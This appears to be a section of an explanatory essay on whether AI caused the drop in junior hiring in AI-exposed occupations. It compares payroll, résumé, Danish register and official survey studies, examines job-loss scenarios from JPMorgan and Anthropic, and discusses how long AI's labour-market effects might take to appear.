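The gap has little effect on total employment because it involves few workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 held a little over 7% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, and 57% of these workers were in the two most exposed groups. The 21-point difference in growth therefore amounts to about 0.9% of all jobs. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

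The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. People spend at most four years in the 22–25 bracket, so its headcount depends almost entirely on recent hiring, while an older bracket includes many people hired long ago. Any slowdown in hiring for office work would therefore show up first among the young, whatever its cause, which makes the age pattern weaker evidence that AI caused the gap than it first appears.

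A second pattern points more specifically to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to separate occupations in which people use Claude mainly to automate tasks from those in which they use it mainly for assistance. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in automating use was associated with a fall in employment of about 10%, while assisting use had no clear relationship with employment. Among those aged 41 to 49, assisting use was associated with slightly higher employment. The difference between automating and assisting use also appears in occupations that people cannot do remotely, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that tasks that are easy to hand to AI may also be easy to outsource to another country.

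### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the AI explanation in an earlier version of the study was flawed. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to interest rates. The decline in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, hardly changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. A stronger reply is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

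Firms had also hired heavily for exposed occupations during the pandemic. Young people's employment in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. That fall reversed the earlier rise and took relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–19 level, so a correction of over-hiring cannot explain the whole decline unless firms overcorrected. The result also holds without technology firms or computer occupations.

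Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the decline from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is not statistically significant. The adjusted figure is better if the pandemic damaged young graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. It is impossible to tell which is true from these data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

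### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work is another cause. They argue that it makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

In separate tests of AI and remote work, the share of new hires going to junior workers fell by around five percentage points by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one. When both were tested together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The two exposures have a rank correlation of 0.77, so researchers who include only AI can easily attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

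Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a decline linked to AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler classify seniority from job titles and work histories in online résumés, while the payroll study uses age. Lambert and Schindler also measure a share, which would not change if firms cut junior and senior hiring by the same percentage.

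The timing counts against AI as the original cause. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, dates the decline in junior hiring to early 2022. Lambert and Schindler date the break in the same chart to late 2022, but even that is early for AI. Only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America, a policy research group. In a February 2026 follow-up, the Stanford researchers gave a wider range for when AI's effects began, from 2022 to 2024, according to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*

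Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the gap was still growing in mid-2026, or why it is concentrated where people use AI to automate. Deming's title suggests a combination of the two. In that account, remote work turned junior jobs into written instructions and digital files, which later made the jobs easier to automate. A statistical comparison that treats remote work and AI as rival explanations for the decline would miss this combined effect.

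### Young graduates

Unemployment among young US graduates has risen too, but many of them work in occupations with little exposure to AI, and their position began to worsen before AI was common. Employ America points out that recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other working-age people before the pandemic, and that the gap has grown since early 2021. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that linked the rise to remote jobs and found that AI did not explain it.

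The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. This is good evidence that the labour market is generally weak, but that weakness could be hiding an additional effect of AI. In the payroll data, the gap between exposed and other occupations also appears in jobs that seldom require a degree.

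### Denmark's registers

All of these comparisons rely on how exposed an occupation is to AI, without observing who uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) includes that information for Denmark. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes how the researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

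One study compared how earnings and hours changed for people and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots and for those that did not. It found no effect on either two years after the launch of ChatGPT, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers did add new tasks, such as overseeing AI, and some adopters moved to better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings.

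The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that Humlum and Vestergaard also found the American age pattern in Denmark, but that it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged AI use. This counts against AI as the cause, because firms that encourage its use should then cut junior hiring more than others. In US résumé data, however, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so either result could reflect other differences between them.

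| Study | Comparison | Result | What the design cannot separate or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people in more and less exposed US occupations, to June 2026 | 19% gap | AI from education and other shocks to the same occupations |
| Lambert and Schindler | Occupations with different exposure to AI and to remote work, four countries, to 2025 | Remote work's effect remains, AI's shrinks | A joint effect of AI and remote work, or a cut in hiring at all levels |
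| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish adopters and non-adopters, two years after ChatGPT | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours | Effects on both groups alike, or effects of later AI agents |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | US firms that did and did not adopt AI | Junior employment falls at adopters | AI from whatever led those firms to adopt it |

### Official figures and the Stanford tracker

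Official US surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records. In the American Community Survey, employment of the youngest workers grew 2.2 points less from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. The payroll sample shows a gap of 13.2 points over a comparable period. But the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, where much knowledge work takes place, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

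The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and employment among workers of all ages in the monthly Current Population Survey. Anthropic's economists looked for rising unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations. According to Fortune (2026), they said in March that a doubling from 3% to 6% would be clearly visible and had not happened. If those occupations employ a quarter of all workers, such a doubling would add only about 0.75 percentage points to national unemployment. Their test could still miss unemployment among beginners, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job and therefore assigns no occupation to graduates who have never had a job.

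The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks 12 national indicators of what it calls transformation, meaning explosive growth in which capital takes over from labour. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two strong. One of the two is the share of income that goes to capital instead of wages, but that share has been rising for a long time, so its rise is weak evidence of AI's effects. Growth in total factor productivity showed no break. The tracker tests for a far more extreme change than the loss of some office jobs, so AI could be doing considerable harm to young workers even though seven of the 12 indicators show no evidence of transformation.

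### What the job-loss scenarios assume

In November 2026, JPMorgan's wealth management division estimated that AI could put 24 million knowledge jobs at risk worldwide over five years. The estimate's two main assumptions are that half of companies' AI spending goes towards replacing jobs they would otherwise have filled, and that AI costs half as much as the workers it replaces (Rai, *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk*).

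Under the second assumption, each dollar spent on replacement removes two dollars of wages. Since half of the spending goes to replacement, the wages lost equal total spending on AI. The 24 million is therefore mostly a forecast of AI budgets converted into salaries. If companies spent a quarter of the money on replacement instead of half, the same calculation would give 12 million. The 24 million also includes vacancies that firms never fill, and JPMorgan itself thinks jobs are more likely to change than disappear.

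Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) sets out three scenarios for the US in 2030. The results depend on what AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does on its own, how productive it makes them, and how long displaced workers need to find new work.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI matters about as much as the internet did | +1.6% | Unemployment within its historical range |
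| Substantial | AI can do half of knowledge work, but people still do most tasks without it | +8.3% | Wages roughly flat |
| Extreme | AI does nearly all knowledge work alone and creates almost no new tasks for people | +32.4% | Wages down more than 10%, unemployment above that of a typical recession |

The extreme scenario probably requires both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. None of the scenarios includes government responses, business cycles or highly capable robots. Some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. Anthropic gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so quoting any of them as the company's forecast would be wrong. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next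 year or two could show which path the economy is on.

### How long the lag could be

The payroll data cover more than three and a half years since ChatGPT's release and show no widespread job losses. If AI caused the gap among young workers, it affected their hiring within one to three years, but any effect on experienced workers takes longer to appear than the period the data cover.

The models of 2022 could not do whole pieces of professional work. The first model to clearly outperform the experts on GDPval came out in December 2025, which leaves only six months of payroll data. Suppose firms responded at once by replacing only half of the people who left exposed occupations, and that 15% leave each year. Headcount would have fallen by almost 4% by June, which should be visible in the data. If they replaced four in five, it would have fallen by 1.5%, which could easily be mistaken for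 an ordinary slowdown. The data therefore rule out an immediate and drastic response but not a gradual one.

The gap among young workers has not widened faster as models improved. It grew by 5.6 points a year up to July 2025 and by 4.4 points a year after that. Either employers have not yet reacted to the newer systems, or something other than AI accounts for much of the gap.

The upper limit on the lag comes from Amodei's forecast, whose five years end in May 2030. In flat employment data alone, a very long lag looks the same as no effect. A lag of between about six months and almost four and a half years, counted from December 2025, would fit both the payroll data and his forecast. If the lag is two years, experienced workers in exposed occupations should start to fall behind around the end of 2027.
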